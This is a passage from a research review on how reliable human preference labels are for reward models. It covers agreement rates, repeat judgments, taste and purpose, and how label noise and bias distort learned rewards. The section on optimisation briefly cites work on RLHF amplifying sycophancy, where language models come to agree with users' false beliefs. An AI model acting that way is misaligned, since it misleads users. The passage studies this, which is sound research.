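The best-known studies of text preferences report agreement rates close to those for images. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the people who labelled the training data for InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human preferences. A separate group that had not passed the same screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports 73% agreement between researchers who compared summaries. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

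*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that two people judging chatbot answers for MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner. When ties counted as a third answer, agreement on the first turn of the conversation fell to 63%, and the rate expected from guessing fell from 50% to 33%. People would seem to agree much more often about text than about images if the 81% were compared with ImageReward's 65.3%, but about equally often if the 63% were used.

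Ties lowered agreement in two recent studies, one of images and one of text. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of images. When two of them both chose a side, they agreed 83.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa with ties included was 0.49. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of written answers, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47. Of the disagreements, 63% were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. When both picked a winner, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68. The 83.8% agreement on images would give the same kappa if left and right were chosen equally often.

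Despite the similar scores, people may have agreed slightly less about the written answers than about the images. To calculate its alpha of 0.47, the text study coded each verdict by the name of the winning model. With six models, this lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same alpha corresponds to less raw agreement than it would if verdicts were coded as left or right.

| Study | Medium | What people compared | Agreement of two people | Kappa or alpha |
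|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Images | Outputs mostly from Stable Diffusion | 65.3% annotators, 71.2% researchers | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Images | Outputs of nine generators; photographs | 78.1%; 61.6% to 93.1% by pairing | – |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | Images | Outputs of differently trained generators | 83.8%, ties left out | 0.49, ties included |
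| Wiles and colleagues | Images | Match to the prompt | – | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Arabzadeh and colleagues | Images | Grids of eight | – | 0.41 to 0.62, ties included |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Text | Answers to instructions | 72.6% and 77.3% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Text | Chatbot answers | 81%, ties left out; 63%, ties included | – |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Text | Chatbot answers | – | 0.47, ties included |
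| *What Proves You Wrong* | Text | Research proposals | – | 0.24 |

The lowest figure in the table, an alpha of 0.238, is for text. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports it for people who chose the better of two research proposals, and attributes it to the subjectivity of such open-ended comparisons. At the other extreme, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between the scores that nine people gave 300 chatbot answers.

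Studies of ratings often report another statistic, the intraclass correlation ICC(2,k), which measures how reliable the average of $k$ people's ratings is. It rises as more people take part, so comparing studies of different sizes requires converting it to the reliability of one person:

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)\,r_k}$$

*An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026) reports agreement of 0.859 for the average of six people who rated images, which implies 0.50 for one person. The nine raters of chatbot answers reached 0.996 together, or 0.97 each. Broukhim and Weibel (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, found about 0.74 for text with about nine raters, or 0.24 each. Agreement about text can therefore be much higher or much lower than this image result, depending on the task.

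Broukhim and Weibel come closest to a fair test of whether the medium matters. They had people judge the same content for 100 prompts both as text and as speech. Agreement among about nine raters reached 0.81 for speech, slightly higher than for text. But judgments of the same content in the two media agreed hardly more than chance, so changing the medium apparently changed what people preferred as well as how consistently they preferred it.

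A similar test for images and text is harder to design, because no picture has the same content as an essay. A researcher could at least use the same people, instructions and tie rule for both, and choose pairs with similar gaps in quality. *Omni-Reward* (2025) uses the same format across media, in which annotators write down a criterion and then mark one response as better or both as equivalent. But the annotators were the paper's authors, who may agree more than outsiders would, and a shared format does not make the pairs equally difficult.

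Filtering also complicates the comparison. Xu and colleagues drew their test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. The text study with five judges started with six and dropped the one who agreed least with the others. When Wiles and colleagues kept only prompts that people had rated consistently, they discarded almost half of one prompt set and over a quarter of the other. Average alpha on side-by-side choices rose from 0.45 to 0.47 for the first set and from 0.55 to 0.62 for the second.

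A consensus rule can also make a divided group look united. *TIT-Score* counts six votes for one image, two for the other and seven ties as strong consensus, although only 40% of the judges preferred the winner. Training people to apply a shared standard can raise agreement too. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three specially trained in-house raters of text all agreed 81% of the time. Agreement among three people is a much stricter test than agreement between two, but many of the labels were heavily skewed towards one answer, which makes unanimity easier.

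These studies offer little support for the claim that image labels are less consistent than text labels. Agreement ranges from barely above chance to over 80% for both images and text, and the choice of pairs affects it more than any difference between the two media found in these studies.

### Asking the same person twice

Agreement between people does not show how consistent each person is over time, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls "stability". Researchers usually measure stability by giving someone the same items again later. This takes time and money, and people may grow tired or careless.

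In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way). Preferences first rated "much better" held in 73.9% of 46 cases, and those rated "slightly better" held in 58.6% of 29. One would expect stronger preferences to hold more often, but with so few comparisons the gap could be chance.

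This rate of self-agreement is lower than the 73% to 77% at which different people agreed in several older text studies, probably because the pairs were harder to judge. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, and the only difference was whether it had access to the user's personal information. The repeat session also offered "about the same" as an answer, and switching to it counted as a change.

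Repeated image judgments are harder to find. Zhao and colleagues showed each expert 30 pairs of paintings a second time, and the experts repeated their answers in 78.3% to 93.3% of cases. These rates are well above 68.0%, but the experts may have remembered their first answers, since as few as ten other pairs separated the two showings. At most 4.47% of triples formed an inconsistent pattern, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with 25% for random choices without ties.

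Unless these repeat rates are inflated because the experts remembered their earlier answers, some of the disagreement between experts must come from lasting differences between them. If momentary slips were the only cause, five experts would be unanimous on about half of the pairs even at the lowest repeat rate, but they were unanimous on only 42.4%.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two responses were, hints at the same pattern for text. When people saw a pair again in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. But agreement between people on overall similarity was low, with an alpha of 0.373. These ratings measure similarity rather than preference, but they show that people can be fairly consistent individually and still disagree with each other.

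### From disagreement to error

An agreement rate of 65.3% does not mean that 34.7% of labels are wrong. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each person independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

and solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

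ImageReward's 65.3% agreement then implies that each annotator is wrong on about 22% of pairs. The implied error rate is 17% for ImageReward's researchers and 12.5% for HPD v2, where overall agreement is 78.1%. HPD v2's lowest and highest agreement rates, 61.6% and 93.1%, imply error rates of 26% and 4%.

Researchers who add artificial noise to labels need to convert between individual error rates and agreement rates to choose a realistic amount. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reverses 10% of outcomes in one test, "roughly matching typical human-disagreement rates on image preferences". If each person erred 10% of the time, two people would agree on 82% of pairs. People agree that often when one image is clearly better, but much less often in ImageReward. If the 10% instead means how often two people disagree, each person's error rate would be only about 5%.

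The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, but the HPD v2 results contradict this. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on the right answer for 30.6% of pairs and chooses at random for the rest. Agreement is still 65.3%, but 34.7% of individual choices now differ from the answer designated as right. As long as people do no worse than chance on any pair, the ImageReward result is consistent with an average error rate between 22% and 35%. "Error" is a poor word for the random choices, since neither image in those pairs is really better.

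HPD v2 allows a rough check of the formula. One person's choices matched the averaged ranking on 85.0% of pairs and differed on 15.0%. That is somewhat more than the 12.5% the formula gives, as expected when pairs vary in difficulty.

Lasting differences in taste cause a more serious problem. If 22% of people always preferred the image that everyone else rejected, and nobody ever made a mistake, two randomly chosen people would again agree about 65% of the time. Asking people to judge the same pairs again can distinguish this group from one in which everyone has the same taste and errs on 22% of pairs, but the agreement rate can't.

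The formula also fails when people make the same mistake. Suppose everyone overlooks an extra finger in a fifth of pairs and chooses the flawed image, but chooses correctly in the rest. Agreement is 100%, so the formula gives an error rate of zero, although 20% of the labels are wrong.

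## Why people choose different images

Zhang, Liu and colleagues polled 25 people, who judged the two pictures of the girl who used to be a cat on both beauty and match to the prompt. Eighteen preferred the left picture and seven the right. Pick-a-Pic records the right one as the winner, so its label matches the minority's choice. With only 25 people polled, the result is consistent with anything from a nearly even split in the wider public to an 88% majority for the left picture.

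Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat the split as a difference of taste, but there are other possible explanations. The Pick-a-Pic user who chose the image on the right had also written the prompt, and may have pictured something the 25 participants could not know. Some participants may have cared more about beauty, and others about how well the image matched the prompt. Some may also have seen little difference between the images and guessed.

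The researchers asked each person only once and did not ask how sure they were. Liu and Okatani (2019), in *Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences*, suggest also asking annotators how confident they are. When people disagree confidently, it is probably because their tastes differ, whereas hesitant disagreement suggests that they find the images about equally good. Liu and Okatani assume that a very confident person would always repeat the choice, a somewhat confident one would repeat it 75% of the time, and an unconfident one 50% of the time. Testing those figures would require asking the same people again.

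### What the prompt leaves out

Kirstain and colleagues tested how well outsiders can predict the choice of the person who wrote the prompt. They used 500 image pairs from Pick-a-Pic, each with a different prompt from a different user. The outsiders, whom the paper calls "human experts", were the authors' friends and colleagues. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's label, half a point if exactly one of the two was a tie, and zero otherwise.

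The outsiders scored 68.0% at predicting users' choices, against 56.8% for a random baseline. PickScore, a reward model trained on other Pick-a-Pic choices, scored 70.5%. Kirstain and colleagues call this "superhuman", meaning that it beat people who did not know the user's context, idea or motivation. PickScore lacked this information too, since it receives only the prompt and the image. Its score therefore does not show that it can identify what users wanted, or that it would predict a user's choice better than the same user would if asked again.

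A model that learns what most people prefer can match a stranger's choice more often than an individual judge who answers according to their own taste. In the poll about the cat girl, a program that always picked the left image would match 72% of the participants, but two participants drawn at random would match each other only 58% of the time. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that the average AI rating of beauty was closer to the human average than individual people's ratings were.

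PickScore's lead is also small. A gap of 2.5 points on 500 pairs is about 12 pairs, and chance in the selection of pairs could shift either score by about 4 points. The treatment of ties may also have helped the models. Kirstain and colleagues used separate data to tune how readily each model called a tie, but let the human judges decide for themselves when to call one. If 13.6% of the labels were ties, calling every pair a tie would score 56.8%, which is probably the source of the random baseline. A judge who guessed a winner whenever they were unsure would average only 50% on those pairs.

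The 68.0% also doesn't measure the effect of unknown intent alone, because the outsiders differed from the users in taste as well as in what they knew, and some users may have clicked the wrong image. To isolate the effect of intent, researchers would have to tell some judges what the user had in mind and compare their choices with those of judges who saw only the prompt.

### Beauty against accuracy

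An image can be the more beautiful of two and the less faithful to the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who built the MHP dataset, show a pair in which the more attractive image has two boats on a river and matches the prompt less well than its rival. People may agree about both qualities and still choose differently. Suppose that a person $u$ gives beauty $b$ a weight $w_u$ and match to the prompt $m$ the remaining weight:

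$$r_u(c,x) = w_u\,b(x) + (1-w_u)\,m(c,x)$$

If the left image scores 2 points higher on beauty but 1.5 points lower on matching the prompt, people who give beauty more than 43% of the weight will choose it, and others will choose the right image. The same person may also choose differently on two occasions if they notice the extra boat only once.

The MHP annotators rated both images in each pair from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality. The researchers turned each set of ratings into a win, loss or tie. Neither beauty nor match predicts the overall winner well. CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image fits a text, predicted the winner 63.7% of the time, and a beauty predictor that ignores the prompt did so 62.9%of the time.

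Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report that a model trained on one criterion often does worse at predicting the others. Their reward model, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), therefore takes the criterion as an input. For example, words such as "light" and "color" represent aesthetics, and the model uses them to select which parts of the prompt should affect the score. Reward models that give only one score must combine the criteria in some balance. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, though these sometimes matched the prompt less closely.

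People still disagree when they judge each criterion separately. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), annotators rated images on a five-point scale for realism and freedom from visible faults. The images came from three generators, using prompts that often cause such faults. For 62.2% of the images, the gap between the highest and lowest rating exceeded the researchers' threshold for extreme disagreement. Two people may see the same bent finger, but one may rate the image a 2 and the other a 4. Annotators varied less when they marked the faulty regions instead of rating the image.

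Even a narrow criterion can combine two questions. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of professional designers' judgments, one group of designers judges the craft of the lettering and another group judges whether the requested words appear correctly. A poster can have well-crafted lettering but show the requested words incorrectly, or the reverse.

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare pairs of images overall and on eight attributes. Annotators were unsure which image they preferred in 49.5% of overall judgments. They were unsure less often about distortion (31.3%) and photorealism (37.5%), but more often about which image was captivating (62.5%) or funny (98.6%). Many pairs probably contained nothing funny, so the last figure may reveal little about people's sense of humour. The eight attribute questions took 186 seconds in total, compared with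 53 seconds for the overall choice.

Collins and colleagues also found that reward models trained on AI-generated scores for separate attributes predicted people's satisfaction with an image less well than a model trained directly on people's overall ratings. In an artificial test where a fixed rule about three attributes decided which images were good, scores for those three attributes improved the reward model, while scores for unrelated attributes made it much worse. Breaking a preference into parts may therefore help only if developers know which parts matter to people.

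### What the picture is for

People may want a quiet background for phone wallpaper but a bold figure for a T-shirt. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of purpose in *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, using 1,338 prompts with four images each. Nine annotators rated the images from 1 to 4 for use in a presentation, as phone wallpaper or on a T-shirt. They were split into three groups, and each group considered a different use for any given prompt. One picture of a hedgehog received ratings of 1, 3 and 2 as wallpaper but 4, 3 and 3 as a T-shirt design.

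The researchers measured agreement about a single use by comparing each annotator's ratings with the average of the other two, using a version of Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.35 for wallpaper, 0.44 for presentations and 0.45 for T-shirts. When they compared the average ratings for different uses, alpha was 0.46 between presentations and T-shirts, but only 0.30 between wallpaper and presentations and 0.29 between wallpaper and T-shirts.

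An average of three people's ratings varies less by chance than one person's, so if purpose made no difference, agreement between uses should have been higher than agreement within them. For wallpaper it was lower, which suggests that people wanted something different from a wallpaper image. The evidence that people wanted different images for presentations and T-shirts is much weaker.

Annotators still disagreed a lot when they were told the purpose of the image. For a prompt about a T-shirt reading "Carpe Diem", one annotator gave a 2 because of distortion, another a 3 because the image matched the prompt, and a third a 1 because the words were missing. The study had no group without a stated purpose, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement in ordinary preference labels comes from annotators imagining different uses.

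### Shared and private taste

Psychologists have a way of separating lasting differences in taste from momentary changes of mind. The method, which the psychologist Hönekopp introduced for ratings of faces, requires people to rate the same images twice. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used it to calculate a "beholder index":

$$b = \frac{V_{\text{person}\times\text{image}}}{V_{\text{person}\times\text{image}} + V_{\text{image}}}$$

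$V_{\text{image}}$ is the variation in ratings due to some images being more popular than others with everyone. $V_{\text{person}\times\text{image}}$ is the variation due to particular people consistently liking particular images more or less than other people do. The index is 0 if all lasting taste is shared and 1 if it is all private.

*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* cites Hönekopp's finding that about half of lasting taste in faces was shared, although the proportion depended on how varied the faces were. Leder and colleagues had 95 women, mostly psychology students, rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Among those who followed their own taste, private taste made up 74% of lasting taste in the paintings and 36% in the faces. Those told to ignore their own taste and rate the images as other people would had only slightly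 lower shares, 68% and 27%. Instructing annotators to judge on behalf of the public may therefore remove only a little of their private taste.

The study's correlations show what this would mean for choices between pairs. If two sets of ratings have a correlation of $r$ and follow a bell curve, the chance that both favour the same image in a random pair is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

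Different women's ratings of the paintings had a correlation of about 0.2, which implies that two women would agree on about 56% of pairs of paintings. A woman's two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.71, so she would repeat her choice on about 75% of pairs. For faces, two women would agree on about 68% of pairs, and one woman would repeat her choice on about 80%. Some of the disagreement about paintings comes from momentary changes of mind, but much of it comes from lasting differences in taste.

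In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) calculated how closely each person's ratings of faces, landscapes, architecture and artworks followed the average of everyone else's. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* gives the results as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. *Judgments of mathematical beauty are resistant to revision through external opinion* gives a lower figure for faces, about 0.7, but the same order.

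Each person's ratings were about equally consistent in all four categories, so erratic ratings do not explain the low agreement about art. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), agreement was also highest for faces, followed by landscapes, when people had to press keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen. Vessel suggests that judgments of faces and landscapes have more consequences in daily life, which may lead people to value similar features.

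An earlier experiment by Vessel and Rubin used choices between pairs, as most preference datasets do. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* reports that individuals in the experiment had consistent preferences but agreed little with one another, though they agreed more about real-world images than abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin attribute this difference to people attaching similar meanings to familiar scenes but different meanings to abstract images.

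These proportions may not carry over to generated images. In the experiments, a pair could consist of a forest and a beach, so people who loved forests would choose differently from people who loved beaches. Two images made for the same prompt usually show the same subject, so that kind of taste affects the choice less. But they may also be closer in quality than a randomly chosen good and bad painting, which would give people less reason to agree on the better one. Private taste could therefore account for a larger or smaller share of preference labels than it did of choices in these studies.

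Average scores can hide such differences. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports that the average beauty ratings from two halves of a group had a correlation of 0.976, while the correlation between individual people's ratings averaged only 0.40. For *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) selected images with the same average beauty rating but very different amounts of disagreement. A reward model that learned the average perfectly would give these images the same score, even though nearly everyone would moderately like some of them, while others would delight some people and put off the rest.

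### Predicting one person's choices

If private taste is stable, a person's past choices should help predict new ones. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. Fifteen people rated each image. The researchers trained a model, PAM∃LA, to predict each person's rating from the image, the prompt, the person's demographic details and what the model had learned from their earlier ratings. For a new person, the model uses their ratings of 15 images to find known users with similar preferences, then combines what it has learned about those users.

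The clearest test used pairs of images on which two people disagreed. A model that scores each image the same for everyone is right about exactly one of the two people, so its accuracy is 50%. PAM∃LA's accuracy was 61.4% for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people, so it had learned something about individual taste, though not much from 15 ratings. On all pairs, it predicted new people's preferences correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which does not adapt to the individual. Accuracy rose to nearly 80% when the researchers excluded pairs that a person had rated almost equally.

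Maerten and colleagues also had a language model rewrite prompts to produce images that PAM∃LA predicted a particular person would like. In 7,650 comparisons, people slightly preferred images made for their own taste to images made for someone else's. The difference was 27 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons. Images made for other people's tastes also beat those from the original prompts, so much of the improvement came from features that people generally liked.

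*Personalize at Test Time* reports a larger gain for 631 Pick-a-Pic users. Its method assigns every image 50 scores, which the researchers derived from about 500 visual attributes such as art style, mood and colour palette. It then learns how much weight each user gives each score. To help with users who made few choices, it starts from weights shared by all users and learns how each user's weights differ. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of the choices the researchers had set aside, compared with 69.5% for shared weights.

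Some of that gain may come from the model learning what a user wanted for a particular prompt rather than their general taste. This could happen if pairs from one user's long session on a single prompt appear in both the training and test data. Setting aside whole prompts for testing would avoid this. The researchers also used the personal weights to generate new images, which won 63.0% of comparisons with the unmodified generator's images. However, GPT-5.5 judged these comparisons from each user's past choices, instead of the users judging them themselves.

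*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a reward model that infers from a user's earlier choices which criteria matter to them, writes those criteria out in words and uses them to evaluate new images. This could distinguish between two people who rate every quality of an image the same but give different weight to beauty and accuracy.

People are poor at predicting one another's taste, even with plenty of information. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs and take part in an interview about their preferences. For each of five other people, participants then studied 255 ratings and the interview results, and predicted that person's ratings of 45 more photographs. Their predictions were worse than the average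 rating from everyone except the person being predicted. Even with this information, their errors tended to lean towards their own ratings.

Abe and colleagues' AI system predicted people's ratings with smaller errors than the differences between their original ratings and the ones they gave at least two weeks later. This comparison favors the system because a difference between two sessions includes the chance variation in both, while the system's error includes the variation in only one. If the variation is equal and independent in the two sessions, a perfect record of someone's lasting taste would have errors about 30% smaller than the differences between sessions. The system's smaller errors therefore do not mean that its model of people's tastes was more accurate than their own understanding.

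### Which causes also affect text

People can choose different written answers because the user's intent is unknown, because each answer is better in a different way, or because their own purposes and tastes differ. A user may ask for a summary without saying whether it is for a child or a specialist. One answer may be more accurate and another easier to read. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* lists technical writing and peer reviews, alongside art and voices, among the things for which researchers have found individual preferences.

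Not knowing what the user wants is probably a bigger problem for images than for text. Any picture of a horse has a particular pose, light, background and viewpoint, and a short prompt specifies few of these. A written answer also involves unstated choices, such as tone and length, but a factual question usually makes clear what kind of answer the user wants.

Taste matters less for text when an answer is either right or wrong, as in mathematics. Images can raise factual questions too, and how much people agree about a picture can depend on what they are judging. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, different people's ratings of the gender of unfamiliar faces had a correlation of 0.79, close to the 0.87 between one person's two sets of ratings. For ratings of how dominant a face looked, the correlation was 0.37 between people and 0.62 for the same person. Choosing between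 two poems may therefore be more like choosing between two paintings than choosing between two solutions to an equation.

Differences in knowledge probably cause more disagreement about text than about images. An annotator can take in a whole picture at a glance and notice a sixth finger without training. A false statement in a long medical answer may sound convincing to everyone except a doctor, so two careful people with the same taste and purpose could still choose different answers.

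## What theory predicts from few and unreliable labels

Random labelling mistakes shrink the learned reward predictably and make it less precise. More labels restore the precision but don't reverse the shrinkage. Shared mistakes and lasting differences of taste distort the reward in other ways, and optimisation can enlarge these distortions.

### Random flips shrink the reward

Suppose that a share $p$ of careful choices would favour image A over image B, and that each choice has the same probability $e$ of entering the record backwards. A label favours A either because someone preferred A and the record is right, or because someone preferred B and the record is wrong. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

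$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

ImageReward's agreement figures imply that 22% of labels are flipped, if every pair has a right answer and is equally hard. At that rate, if 90% of careful choices favour image A, only 72.4% of labels do. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two images is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other, so the flipped labels shrink the fitted gap from $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ to $\ln(0.724/0.276) = 0.96$.

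Large gaps shrink by a larger fraction than small ones. A pair that splits 60 to 40 keeps 55% of its gap, while the 90-to-10 pair keeps 44%. Even if everyone prefers A, only 78% of labels favour it, so the gap measured from people's direct comparisons cannot exceed 1.27.

The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with one another. If A beats B in 90% of careful choices and B beats C in 90%, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C in 98.8%. Label flips reduce the gaps to 0.96 between A and B, 0.96 between B and C, and 1.23 between A and C. No set of scores can reproduce these gaps, because the gap between A and C should be the sum of the other two. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit puts neighbouring images 0.75 apart.

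The order of the images is still correct, and the shrinkage does limited harm. The ideal generator depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting generator. If label flips halved every reward gap between images, halving $\beta$ would restore the same generator. This correction works approximately for pairs with similar rewards, because their gaps all shrink by nearly the same factor.

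The 22% is probably too high for this calculation, because it also includes the inconsistent choices between close pairs that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for.

### How many more labels flips require

If developers know the flip rate, they can recover $p$ from the observed share $f$ of labels that favour A:

$$\hat p = \frac{f-e}{1-2e}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}{n\,(1-2e)^2}$$

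Dividing by $1-2e$ undoes the shrinkage but magnifies the sampling error of the $n$ labels. For close pairs, flips hardly change $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$, so the number of labels needed for a given precision grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$. This factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 3.2 at 22% and 25 at 40%. At a flip rate of 22%, a majority vote on a 60-to-40 pair needs about 213 labels to pick the more popular image 95% of the time, compared with about 65 if the labels are accurate. The increase is larger for lopsided pairs. When $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.22, measuring the split to a given precision takes about seven times as many labels as it would without flips.

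Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find the same factor for a whole language model trained on preferences. Their guarantee on the model's error grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Keeping the guarantee unchanged therefore takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. The result concerns an upper limit on the error and a simplified model, so it indicates how the requirement grows but does not give a label count for a real image generator.

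A developer with a fixed budget must also choose between labelling new pairs and asking more people about the same ones. Suppose three people judge each pair, each with an independent 22% chance of recording the wrong answer. The majority answer is then wrong 12.4% of the time. By the rule above, a majority label is worth 1.8 single labels, but it takes three judgments. If new pairs are free, it is therefore better to label three times as many pairs once each.

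Generating the images for new pairs costs money. On these figures, three votes per pair are the better buy if a new pair costs more than about 1.5 times as much as a judgment. At the $0.04 per image that Arena listed for its top-ranked art generator, a new pair costs 8 cents. A judgment that takes eight seconds costs about 3 cents at a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, so repeated votes would be the better buy. With a cheap open generator, more pairs would be. The calculation leaves out the new subjects that new prompts bring, which favour more pairs, and the difference between a 3-0 and a 2-1 vote, which a majority label discards.

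*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about crowdsourced labels in general. When examples are cheap and annotations expensive, it is better to label many examples once than a few repeatedly, as long as worker quality is above a threshold.

This accounting leaves out another use of repeated judgments. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains that statistical models can use them to estimate the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, which separates an annotator's systematic bias from random error. Some of these models also estimate how difficult each item is. However, they estimate a person's bias by comparing that person with others, so if everyone makes the same mistake, the models will treat it as the true label.

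### Errors that more labels do not remove

Suppose people judging quickly lean towards saturated colours, and on reflection would be evenly split between a vivid picture and a muted one. Quick judgments favour the vivid picture 55% of the time. The expected squared error of the observed share $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-p)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias, here 5 percentage points. With 100 labels, the typical random error is also about 5 points. With 10,000 it is half a point, but the estimate has settled on 55% and the bias is still 5 points. A larger dataset would only make developers more confident in the wrong number.

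Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose one way this could happen. Annotators working under the same stressful conditions may shift their preferences in the same direction, and such a shift would survive averaging. Their paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no measurements of how large the shift is. They also note that correlated errors reduce the effective number of independent labels, even if the errors have no overall direction. If any two annotators' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judgments are worth

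$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 people are worth about 17, and no number of people is worth more than 20.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of one-sided error in text labels. In two datasets, annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would have largely cancelled out. But part of the shift may come from real differences of opinion between the annotators who were kept and those removed.

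Errors that favor neither image can also produce a bias if they are more common for some images than for others. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), preference noise typically depends on the item, with more disagreement over complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose an intricate picture would beat a plain rival in 90% of careful choices, and a simple picture would beat the same rival in 80%. If people mistakenly reverse the careful choice in 35% of comparisons with the intricate picture and 5% of those with the simple one, the labeled win rates are 62% and 77%. Both pictures still beat the rival, but the simple one now looks better than the intricate one.

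Optimisation then enlarges whatever bias the reward has learned. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact expression for this while studying why language models come to agree with users' false beliefs. Let $g$ be 1 if an output has some trait and 0 otherwise. In the notation used here, the trait's frequency changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(c)}$$

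The trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany a high exponentiated reward in the starting model's outputs. The expression also applies to images. A 55-to-45 bias towards vivid colours corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of a vivid picture by 7.4 if nothing else affects the reward. A generator that made vivid pictures half the time would then make them 88% of the time. If it made them 1% of the time, the share would rise to 7%. The ideal solution cannot introduce a trait that the starting generator never produces.

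Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on the reward that prevents a trait from increasing. This penalty works only for a trait that the developer has identified and can measure, so it would not correct a bias that nobody has noticed.

### One reward for people who disagree

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 60% of people prefer image A and 40% prefer image B. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. If the starting generator produces both images equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds after ideal training are

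$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

The generator ends up assigning 98.3% of the probability to image A, nearly eliminating the minority's choice, even though the reward model represents the population's split exactly.

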